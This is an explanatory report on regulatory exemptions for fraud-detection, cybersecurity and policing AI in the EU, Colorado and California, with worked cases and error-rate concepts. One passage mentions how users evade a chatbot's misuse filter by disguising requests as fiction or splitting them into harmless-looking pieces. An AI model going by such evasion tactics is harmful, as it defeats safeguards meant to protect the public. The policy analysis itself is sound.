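# Regulatory exemptions for fraud detection, security and policing AI, and the alignment risks they create

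## What adversarial-use AI systems are

An adversarial-use AI system is one used on the assumption that some of the people it assesses will try to defeat it. Banks use such systems to block spending on stolen cards, benefits agencies to find false claims, police forces to identify suspects, and email providers to filter spam. Lawmakers often exempt these systems from duties that comparable AI must meet, such as explaining how the system works, on the grounds that openness would help the people the systems are meant to catch. These exemptions, also called carve-outs, affect far more people than thieves and fraudsters, because the same systems assess everyone else too, and the duties removed are often the ones that would reveal mistakes.

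### Two cases

A woman on holiday tries to pay a hotel bill, and her bank's fraud detection program blocks the payment because the sum is large and she used the card in another country that morning. The bank is the operator, the body that runs the system and acts on its output. The woman is the assessed person, meaning anyone the system scores, flags or identifies, whether guilty or innocent. The adversary would be a thief with her card details, but in this case there isn't one. She and every other customer whose payments the program scores are still presumed adversaries, because the program is designed to treat each of them as a possible opponent before there is evidence against them.

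Almost all of those customers are innocent, like her. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or two cents in every thousand euros. The figure covers every kind of payment, not only cards.

A benefits claim can take a similar path. Someone who has just applied for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until the first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that scores the request for fraud risk, and a high score sends it to an employee to approve or decline. According to the department's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), people whose flagged requests were approved by the employee got their money a median of one day after asking, while people whom no fraud control had picked out got it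 the same day. The flag leads to a check rather than an accusation. DWP told Parliament in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (October 2026), that it uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

The adversary is harder to spot in this case because fraudsters file the same form as everyone else. DWP points out that they misrepresent their circumstances, so a false request can look just like the genuine requests of a particular group. Nobody knows exactly how many requests are false. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs that it does not measure the share through random checks but infers it from wider fraud statistics. The resulting estimate for 2024–25 is between nothing and £60 million of fraud and error, out of £0.8 billion in 1.4 million advances. Even at the top of that range, more than 90% of the money was paid correctly.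 The model accounts for little of what DWP stopped. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, credited it with about 7,000 rejected requests over three years, or some 2,300 a year. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that this was less than 0.2% of a year's advances.

### From data to flag

Most adversarial-use systems take in data about a person or an event and produce a score. If the score crosses a threshold, the system flags the case. A person or another program then acts on the flag.

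In the benefits case, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* takes live data from the claim and outputs what its public transparency record calls the "Probability of UC Advance being fraudulent". The department trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the tool flags claimants whose risk score is above the threshold, and staff review them. DWP mixes the flagged requests with others from a control group and tells the reviewer neither the score nor that a model made the referral, so that the flag does not bias the review. In the hotel case, a program declines the guest's payment while she stands at the desk, and no one reviews the decision.

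Someone has to choose the threshold, because the data doesn't determine it. Lowering it catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes how most spam filters use some form of threshold to balance the harm of false alarms against the gains from detection. Whoever sets the threshold also decides whose harm to count in that balance.

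Every assessed case ends in one of four ways. A true positive is a guilty case that the system flags, and a false positive is an innocent one that it flags. A false negative, or miss, is a guilty case that gets through, and a true negative is an innocent one that rightly gets through. Three ratios do most of the work in judging a system:

- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags.
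- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly guilty.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly guilty, before any screening.

People often confuse the first two, and a plain "accuracy" figure shows neither. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018), a police modeller who predicted car collisions says the model looked 100% accurate to senior managers because very few of its 40 million records were crashes. Its precision was 20%. Precision can also be low in card fraud detection. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports raising precision from 0.1166, where roughly one flag in nine was real fraud, to 0.41. For the advances model, DWP says only that flagged requests turn out to be fraudulent about three times as often as those in the control sample. If that sample is representative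 of all requests, most flagged requests come from genuine claimants unless more than about one in six of all requests is fraudulent.

"Turn out to be fraudulent" is imprecise, because DWP counts a flag as correct when an employee goes on to refuse the payment. Refusal is a proxy for fraud, meaning a measurable feature that stands in for what the operator wants to know. Proxies can be biased. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that the ministry used conviction, which it could measure, as a proxy for offending, and that some racial groups might be more likely to be convicted. A model trained on convictions would learn any such difference.

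### A test for adversarial use

An AI system is an adversarial-use system if its operator would no longer need it for the same purpose if everyone it assesses told the truth and made no effort to hide. This test is stricter than asking whether people try to cheat the system, because people also try to cheat many systems that were not built to catch cheating. If a system has two purposes, the test applies to each one separately.

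Spam filtering passes this test easily, because a simple sorting rule could replace the filter if senders labelled their bulk advertising honestly. Spammers instead disguise their messages. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes how they misspell the words that identify spam, replace them with synonyms, or pad the message with words common in legitimate mail. Exam proctoring software, which watches candidates for signs of cheating, also passes, because it would have nothing to detect if every candidate were honest.

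Credit scoring fails the test. Truthful borrowers can still lose their jobs and default, so a lender would want to estimate that risk even if no applicant ever lied. Hiring screens also fail, because an employer with a thousand candid applicants still has to choose among them. A separate check for forged payslips passes, even if it is part of the same software as the credit score.

Whether tax audit selection is adversarial depends on what the model predicts. One tax agency in the study by Veale and colleagues modelled which businesses would run up debts or go bankrupt within six months, a prediction that doesn't involve deceit. Others looked for fraudulent returns. Many selection systems look for both error and fraud, because an honest mistake and a deliberate lie can produce the same wrong number. DWP's newest project also covers both. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit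 Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick existing claims for review, with staff making every decision. The department's reviews check claims "at risk of being incorrect", which could come from a claimant who forgot to report a pay rise or one who invented a rent bill, and only the search for the invented bill is adversarial.

A chatbot's misuse filter, which screens users' messages for attempts to get dangerous help, passes the test in its main function, which is to catch people who disguise a request as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Users who stated openly what they wanted and why would be easy to refuse. If the filter also looks for users in distress to offer them support, that function fails the test, and it doesn't require treating the user as an opponent.

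Operators describe their own purposes, which weakens the test. A lender who wanted lighter rules could call an affordability score a fraud tool. What happens to people after the system flags them is better evidence of its purpose than its name.

### Adversaries and people who respond to incentives

Job applicants polish their résumés, and taxpayers keep better records when they expect an audit. Both are reacting to how someone will judge them. Much early computer science research treated any such reaction as an attack, but *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement.

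In their model a person has features $x$, the system applies a rule $f$, and the person picks the change $a$ that gives the best result after its cost, so as to maximise $f(x+a) - c(a;x)$. Let $Y$ be the underlying fact the operator cares about. The improvement that a rule encourages is the average of $Y$ after people have responded, minus its average before:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after response to } f}] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

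If $I(f)$ is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming, which changes the prediction without changing the fact being predicted. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule are improving. If good programmers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions raise scores without raising skill. Data on who contributes and who is skilled can't alone show which is true. They prove that anyone who reliably designs rules that encourage improvement must also have solved a causal inference problem.

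The causal test alone gives an awkward result for the woman at the hotel. If she tells the bank where she is going before her next trip, she changes its prediction but not the fact that she isn't a thief, so the test counts her as gaming the system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) avoids this result by limiting gaming to conduct that wins an unwarranted benefit, and it expressly excludes people who act to avoid an unjustified negative decision. That definition is better for adversarial-use systems because innocent people who learn how to avoid a false flag are correcting the system's errors, and an operator who counts them as opponents will overstate the threat. Gaming therefore means changing what a system measures to get an undeserved result, without changing the underlying facts, and an adversary is someone who does so on purpose.

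The effect people have on a system is a poor guide to their purpose. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a woman who called whenever her child was out after ten at night, then reported about half an hour later that all was well. The model learned that children go missing at ten o'clock, and the modeller had to remove her from the data by hand. She was a worried parent, but a deliberate attack could have distorted the model in the same way.

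### Five kinds of carve-out

Some legal exemptions for these systems are broader than others. An exclusion from scope means that a law doesn't apply to a system at all. The EU AI Act has such an exclusion for systems used only for national security. An exception from a risk class keeps a system under the law but exempts it from the duties of a stricter category. For example, the Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud.

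An exception from disclosure lets an operator withhold information it would otherwise have to publish. British government departments must publish a standard record of the algorithms they use. In its record for the advances model, DWP withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the tool, what data it trained the model on, and the model's name and version. For each field it cited section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. Someone whose ordinary information request is refused under that exemption can complain and have the refusal reviewed. A researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that no such route exists for the algorithm record, so departments may end up "marking their own homework".

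With a waiver, the duty applies until an official lifts it for a particular system, as United States policy on federal agencies' AI has allowed. A delay leaves the duty unchanged but postpones its start. A system that runs in the meantime is exempt, possibly for years, even though a delay can look like the mildest kind of exemption.

### What alignment means here

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to, which leaves open whose goals count. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever the harm to others, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The rest of this report uses "alignment" in the wider sense, to mean how far a system's behaviour serves the purpose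 that justifies it, counting the interests of everyone it affects.

The gap between the two can be small for a system that recommends films, but it is wide when a system's errors fall on people whom the operator has reason to suspect and little reason to please. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, the 2017 card study, estimates the cost of a wrongly blocked payment by assuming that half of such purchases will not go through on the card and counting the lost 1.75% fee on those. On a €100 purchase, that comes to about 88 cents. The paper acknowledges that merchants bear many other costs, but its estimate leaves them out, along with any harm to the guest at the hotel desk. If a bank tuned its threshold to that figure, the system would do exactly what the bank wanted without accounting for the harm to merchants and customers.

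Public bodies are supposed to share the public's goals, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials tend to give too much weight to mistakes that make headlines, such as releasing a defendant who reoffends, and too little to less visible but more common harms, such as detaining someone unnecessarily. An agency can sincerely hold that preference and build a model that implements it exactly. The alignment question for an adversarial-use system is therefore whether doing what its operator wants also serves the people it assesses and the public purpose that justifies running it.

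## Exemptions for fraud detection, money-laundering and cybersecurity tools

A lender can run two AI models on the same loan application. One estimates whether the applicant will repay, and the other checks for forged documents and stolen identities. An error by either can lead the lender to reject an honest applicant, but lawmakers in the European Union (EU) have put strict duties on credit scoring and exempted fraud detection. Colorado will make a similar distinction from January 2027. California's privacy regulator drafted a fraud exception to one of its main rights and then deleted it.

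### The fraud exception in the EU's AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, but exempts AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this exemption, which the European Parliament added in 2023.

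The exception removes less than its wording suggests, because most fraud detection was never on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes that list as exhaustive. A program that monitors card payments for theft doesn't estimate whether anyone will repay a debt, so it would not be classed as high-risk even without the exception. The exception matters for tools used in lending, which a regulator could otherwise treat as part of evaluating the borrower.

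Four of the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose without creating duties themselves, deal with related tools:

- Recital 58 places outside the high-risk class the systems that EU law provides for to detect fraud in financial services.
- Recital 55 concerns critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, where AI safety components are high-risk. Components that serve only cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so a utility's intrusion detector escapes.
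- Recital 59 keeps the administrative work of tax and customs authorities out of the high-risk category for law enforcement. It does the same for financial intelligence units, the national bodies that analyse banks' reports of suspected money laundering.
- Recital 42 concerns the Act's ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The ban leaves room for tools that find signs of fraud by companies in suspicious transactions, and for customs tools that predict where smugglers hide drugs. The recital offers no such assurance for tools that profile individual people.

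### What an exempt system escapes

The company that builds a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and check the training data for errors, gaps and bias. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. It must also show that the system is accurate and resists attack, assess it against the Act's requirements before sale, and register it in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

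The operator must also assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. A bank must assess how a credit scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone seriously affected by a resulting decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

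None of these duties apply to a fraud model outside the high-risk class. Only the registration, notice and explanation duties would give outsiders any information. Most of what the exemption removes is internal work or paperwork for regulators.

The high-risk duties don't yet apply to the credit model either, because EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Even after the duties start, they won't apply to a system that was already on the market unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems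 have a separate deadline.

### How far the exception reaches

In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines for consultation that explain how it reads the exception. Guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission may change the wording before adopting them.

Under the draft, fraud detection must be the system's main intended use. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered bank statements. The Commission contrasts systems that mainly recognise patterns and anomalies with systems that assess someone's "ability or willingness to repay a loan".

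That contrast is weakest for the fraud that lenders most want to stop. A person who borrows money without intending to repay it is both committing fraud and unwilling to repay. Lenders often treat a missed first payment as a sign of this, so a model that predicts missed first payments screens for both fraudsters and bad credit risks. The company that develops the system, known as the provider, defines its intended purpose, so the party that benefits from the exemption is the first to judge which use is primary.

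The exception also holds when a fraud tool's output feeds into a credit assessment, so a bank can let an exempt fraud score lower an applicant's credit score. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says it will treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system. It is unclear how a lender should apply both passages to a fraud model and a credit model that work in sequence.

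Anti-money-laundering tools look for attempts to disguise the proceeds of crime. The Commission says the fraud exception doesn't cover them, because money laundering isn't financial fraud and other EU laws regulate the work. They fall outside point 5(b) anyway, unless they are intended to assess creditworthiness. A tool whose main purpose is fraud detection stays exempt even if its output affects a credit score, but a money-laundering tool may become high-risk if it is functionally linked to credit scoring and intended for that use.

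Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a listed use out of Annex III. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. A provider can still argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

### Welfare claims and insurance

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits, and it has no fraud exception. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and flags suspicious ones to an employee. It classifies the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

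On this reading, the British model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances would be high-risk if an EU country ran it, because its flags also lead to extra checks and delay. A bank can use the fraud exception when its AI flags a suspicious loan application for the same kind of human check. The rules treat the two differently because of the type of service, rather than the method or the likely harm of a false flag.

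The Commission excludes tax remission (the cancelling of a tax debt) from point 5(a) because it isn't a benefit or service as such. A tax authority that also pays family benefits could therefore run a high-risk model to check benefit claims and an exempt one to check tax returns, even if they used much of the same data.

Point 5(c), on life and health insurance, has no fraud exception either, but this has less effect than it seems because the point covers only risk assessment and pricing. An insurer that builds a fraud feature into its pricing model has a high-risk system, but one that buys a separate fraud detector doesn't have to treat the detector as high-risk. The Commission also says that point 5(c) doesn't cover systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid. The lack of a fraud exception may therefore not help a patient whose insurer wrongly suspects a false claim.

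### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in high-stakes decisions in 2024. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a loan, a job or a home. Developers and operators had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Operators also had to assess each system's impact, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal.

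The 2024 Act exempted anti-fraud technology unless it used facial recognition. The exemption also didn't apply if the tool made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. It therefore had almost no effect, because the Act already excluded tools that played no substantial part in consequential decisions. The same condition about consequential decisions applied to cybersecurity tools.

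In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the 2024 law and whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. The bill applies only to systems that materially influence a consequential decision, and its definition of "consequential decision" excludes several activities, including those relating to technologies for fraud prevention, cybersecurity and controls against money laundering. It drops the 2024 condition, so a fraud tool can be exempt however much it affects the person it flags.

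People lose several rights when a system falls outside the new law. The operator of a covered system must give notice before using it and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The person can ask which system the operator used and what kinds of data went into it. They can also have wrong data corrected and get a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

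The new list of exclusions also treats facial recognition differently. It mentions the technology only in the clause on economic sanctions, which exempts it only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity. The fraud clause expressly includes identity verification and has no such limit, so a face-matching tool that the 2024 exemption would not have covered may be exempt when a company uses it against fraud.

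The scope of an "activity relating to" fraud technology remains unclear. Checking a loan applicant's documents for forgery plainly qualifies. Refusing the loan because of the check might also qualify, or it might be an ordinary lending decision that the law covers. A separate provision supports the second reading, because it lets businesses withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention programs required by law. That provision would be largely unnecessary if every decision involving a fraud tool were already exempt.

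Colorado's fraud exclusion treats banks and benefits agencies alike, unlike the EU's. The new law covers public benefits, but the exclusion applies there too.

### What California businesses may withhold

The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the state's rules in July 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

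The rules apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision about someone without human involvement, in areas including lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) count a review as human involvement only if the reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the power to change the decision. A bank whose staff meet this standard has no duties under this part of the rules, but in the EU a credit scoring system would stay in the high-risk class even with a similar review.

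Firewalls, antivirus programs and spam filters are outside the rules as long as they don't replace human decision-making. Colorado's new law excludes the same technologies without that condition.

A business that the rules do cover must tell people about the technology before using it on them, let them opt out, and answer requests for information afterwards. Both the notice and the answer can leave out some details of how the technology works and how the business uses its output, including trade secrets and anything that would weaken the business's ability to investigate security incidents, resist fraud or other illegal acts, or protect people's physical safety. The business must still state its specific purpose for using the technology, and a generic phrase such as "to improve our services" isn't enough.

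Lawyers have disagreed about whether fraud tools are also exempt from the opt-out. One article in the National Law Review reported that businesses need not offer an opt-out from technology they use only for security, fraud prevention or physical safety. Another listed exceptions only for businesses that offer a human appeal and for certain decisions in education and employment.

The second article is right that the approved regulations contain no fraud or security exception to the opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency deleted the exception from an earlier draft because it was meant to apply only to the profiling of workers and students and to profiling in public places, which the final rules no longer regulate separately. An agency fact sheet on the earlier draft shows the same limit, so the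 exception would never have covered an ordinary loan refusal.

Businesses still have two ways to protect themselves. They can refuse an opt-out request if they have a reasonable, documented belief that the request itself is fraudulent, but they must explain why. They can also avoid offering an opt-out by providing an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The agency concluded that these options balanced consumers' privacy with businesses' need to protect themselves and their customers. For someone wrongly accused of fraud, an appeal may be more useful than an opt-out, because few people would think to opt out before anything went wrong.

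### What industry asked for

Business groups wanted narrower rules in California. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, told the privacy agency that the draft rules exceeded the agency's legal authority and conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Other commenters asked the agency to bring its definition of automated decision-making closer to those in other jurisdictions.

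The California Privacy Protection Agency said it dropped the fraud exception partly because it had narrowed the rules. The draft had covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the final version covers only technology that replaces them or comes close to doing so. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. Companies lost an express exemption for fraud tools, but many of the systems that might have used it were no longer covered.

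Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that European banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties. The delay did not cover the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. The delay particularly helps banks with their credit models, since most of their fraud models would not have faced the high-risk duties.

### A frozen account and a lost loan

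Suppose the woman from the hotel receives a large gift of money from her sister, and her bank's fraud model flags the transfer as suspicious and freezes her account without human involvement. A week later the bank refuses her a loan for home repairs because its credit model uses the fraud flag as an input. Assuming the new AI duties have started in each place, what she can do depends on where she lives.

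The EU's AI Act doesn't class the fraud model as high-risk, so it gives her no right to an explanation of the freeze. She can ask what part the credit model played in the refusal, because that model is high-risk, and the answer might reveal that the fraud flag counted against her. The bank must also make sure the data it feeds into the credit model is relevant, which gives a regulator a reason to ask about the flag. The high-risk duties still wouldn't require anyone to find out how often the fraud model is wrong.

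EU data protection law helps her more with the freeze. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. A bank may make them when a contract requires it or a law authorises it, and the GDPR's recitals mention fraud monitoring as something such a law might cover. If the bank relies on the contract, she can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. She can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't defeat such a request simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

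For the loan, the customer can turn to the EU's revised consumer credit rules, which since November 2026 have let people who face an automated credit assessment ask for a human review and an explanation. If the bank froze the account over suspected money laundering instead of fraud, it would have less freedom to explain why, because the law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities.

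EU equality law bans racial and sex discrimination in access to services and makes no exception for fraud tools. But a customer would need to present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifted to the bank. Figures showing that the fraud model wrongly flags one group more often could be enough. The AI Act's duty to examine data for bias could lead a bank to produce such figures for its credit model, but that duty doesn't apply to its fraud model.

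In Colorado, the freeze falls within the fraud exclusion, so the new law gives her no right to an explanation or review of it. The law might cover the loan refusal. If so, she can correct wrong facts about herself and ask for human review, but the law doesn't require a business to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so the bank could fix a mistaken record of the transfer and still keep the fraud score.

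Two federal laws apply to the refusal in any case. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit, or to tell applicants they can ask for them, and bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age. It covers only credit, so it doesn't help her with the frozen deposit account. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute reports that lenders get from outside agencies, but it generally doesn't count a bank's own records of its dealings with a customer as such reports. She could use it if the flag came from an outside fraud database, but probably not if the bank's own model produced it.

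In California, she would probably get neither an opt-out nor a human appeal from the bank. The state's regulations seem to offer her the most, since they require a bank that automatically denies a financial service to provide one or the other. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and that includes most of the information a bank holds about its retail customers. She would have to rely on the same federal credit laws as in Colorado. The California rules are more useful against companies outside the financial sector. If a large landlord's software rejected her rental application because it wrongly flagged her payslips as forgeries, and no one reviewed the result, the landlord would have to offer her an opt-out or an appeal.

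## Exemptions for police, border and national security systems

The EU's AI Act classifies most police and border systems as high-risk, unlike a bank's fraud model, but it relaxes some duties for them. Many of those duties would have let outsiders see the system. The Act fully exempts only military and national security systems. In the United States, a White House memorandum sets the rules for federal agencies' AI, and the agencies' own officials can waive them.

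### The full exclusion for national security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. The Act therefore doesn't cover a system that a police unit or private contractor uses only for national security, but it does cover one that an intelligence agency also uses for other purposes. The Act gives regulators no right to inspect excluded systems, so any outside scrutiny has to come from national intelligence watchdogs and courts, or from data protection law where it applies.

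The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put a similar exclusion in its 2024 convention on AI. Under Article 3(2), a country doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, finds this hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion and binds the same governments. Someone wrongly targeted by an intelligence agency could still bring a human rights case, but would first have to find out that it had happened.

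Governments defend the exclusion mainly on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act's recitals also cite the specific operational needs of national security work and the national rules that apply to it.

The boundary is hard to draw when one tool has two uses. Suppose a police force buys face-search software for its counter-terrorism unit, and the burglary detectives start using it too. The Act then applies, because national security is no longer the software's exclusive purpose. It is harder to decide which of the force's cases concern national security. In a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions against seriously destabilising acts such as terrorism. As Vogiatzoglou points out, EU law defines public security, which is ordinary police work, in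 much the same terms. The court distinguished the two by the seriousness and timing of the threat. A national security threat is grave and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. A software company can't apply that test when it sells the product, because it doesn't know what threats the buyer will face.

The same judgment may limit the exclusion. The court held that national security activities fall outside EU law only if they are purely governmental, so EU law still applies when a government makes private companies take part. Article 2(3) also covers private companies, and Vogiatzoglou argues that it therefore conflicts with case law that outranks the Act. EU data protection law still applies if an agency's data came from an internet provider or the police.

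Vogiatzoglou suspects that governments will use the exclusion less than its wording allows. A developer that wanted to avoid the Act would have to build separate versions for intelligence agencies and the police, which might not be profitable. This is plausible for commercial products, but less so for tools that an agency builds itself. In either case, an outsider has little chance of discovering that police are using an intelligence tool to investigate ordinary crimes such as burglary.

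The Act also exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI while cooperating with EU police, provided they offer "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, published in April 2025, gives the example of INSIGHT, an analysis platform that Interpol is developing. European forces could send it data and use the results at home without the platform having to meet the Act's requirements. Statewatch is a civil liberties group that openly opposes the growth of police AI, but its catalogue of exemptions is detailed.

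### What police and border agencies still have to do

The high-risk list includes systems that identify people at a distance, assess the reliability of evidence, estimate someone's risk of offending, profile suspects, or help officials decide asylum and visa applications. Developers of these systems will have the same core duties as developers of credit models, from the same postponed date in December 2027. Police must also assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before first using it, so the exemption is only partial.

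Some weaknesses in these rules also apply outside policing. Statewatch objects that developers of most police systems assess their own compliance, with no outside examiner, but the Act lets developers of credit scoring and recruitment systems do the same.

**Live identification in public (Article 5).** Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. These systems recognise people live and at a distance, usually by matching faces on camera to a watchlist. Police may still use them to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law that allows it. A court or independent authority must then approve each use, but in an emergency police can start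 first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

The approving body sees the request, and the data protection authority receives notice of each use. The public gets only an annual summary from the European Commission that leaves out sensitive operational details. The ban doesn't cover border control or searches of recorded footage.

**The two-person check (Article 14(5)).** If a camera at a railway station matches a commuter to a wanted man, normally nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Of all the relaxed duties, this one does the most to prevent a false match from leading to an arrest. The public can read the law that drops the check. The system's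 logs must record who verified each match, so a supervisor can find out whether anyone did, but the commuter has no right under the Act to see those logs.

A developer must normally show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. Article 46 lets police and civil protection authorities use a system that hasn't passed this assessment in an emergency that threatens public security or someone's life. They must request authorisation from the supervisory authority during or soon after its use. The Commission and other member states have 15 days to object to an authorisation, but the people whom the system assessed can't object. If the supervisory authority refuses, the police must stop using the system and discard everything it produced, though this may not help someone they have already arrested. Statewatch doubts that any existing AI system could handle the emergencies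 the article is meant for.

**The non-public register (Article 49(4)).** The EU is setting up a public database of high-risk systems, but police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a closed section. Only the Commission, national supervisors and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, can open it. Entries in the closed section are also shorter, omitting the data a system uses and its operating logic, so even the supervisors have to ask for these separately.

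**Transparency to individuals (Article 50).** People must normally be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system, that a system is reading their emotions, or that a picture is artificial. These duties have exceptions for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, but a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself. The Commission published final guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026, shortly before the duties began to apply. Supervisors can find a police emotion recognition system in the closed register, because the Act classes it as high-risk. An undercover chatbot that only holds conversations doesn't clearly fit any high-risk category, so it might not be in either part of the database.

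**Large EU databases (Article 111).** The longest delay is for the EU's border and policing databases, which hold records on visas, asylum seekers' fingerprints, border crossings and wanted people. AI systems that form part of these databases and enter service before August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, although the Act's bans already apply to them. Two of the databases will use profiling to judge whether a traveller poses a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. Under data protection law, the European Data Protection Supervisor can inspect the EU agencies that run them. Statewatch notes that many of the people these systems assess apply from abroad, where the Act gives them no right to an explanation even after 2030.

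Supervisors can see more than the public, but their access is restricted. A police force that builds its own system keeps the technical documents on its premises, and inspectors need security clearance to read them. Before national authorities share information about a police system, they must consult the force that uses it. Statewatch treats this as a power to restrict the exchange, though a duty to consult is weaker than a veto. Lack of funding may be the greater obstacle. In a 2021 study that Statewatch cites, 80% of national data protection authorities didn't have enough funding for their existing work.

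Police can also test an unfinished system on members of the public without their consent, if asking for consent would make the test impossible. The supervisory authority must approve the plan. The test must not harm its subjects, and the testers must delete the subjects' data afterwards.

### How the exceptions got into the Act

In May 2022, the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for exemptions. Statewatch also describes a less visible campaign by the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers connected to the innovation lab at Europol, the EU's police agency. The group's AI experts lobbied national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council.

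An internal document that Statewatch obtained says this lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position". It mentions remote biometrics, fingerprinting, the duty to publish the systems that police use, and how the Act defines and classifies AI systems. Statewatch adds that French authorities played a key part in weakening the safeguards.

The document is the police's own account of their success, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate. However, its claim about publication fits the outcome. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have listed police systems in the public database, and the final Act moved them to the closed section. That doesn't prove the lobbying caused the change, because interior ministries may have wanted it anyway.

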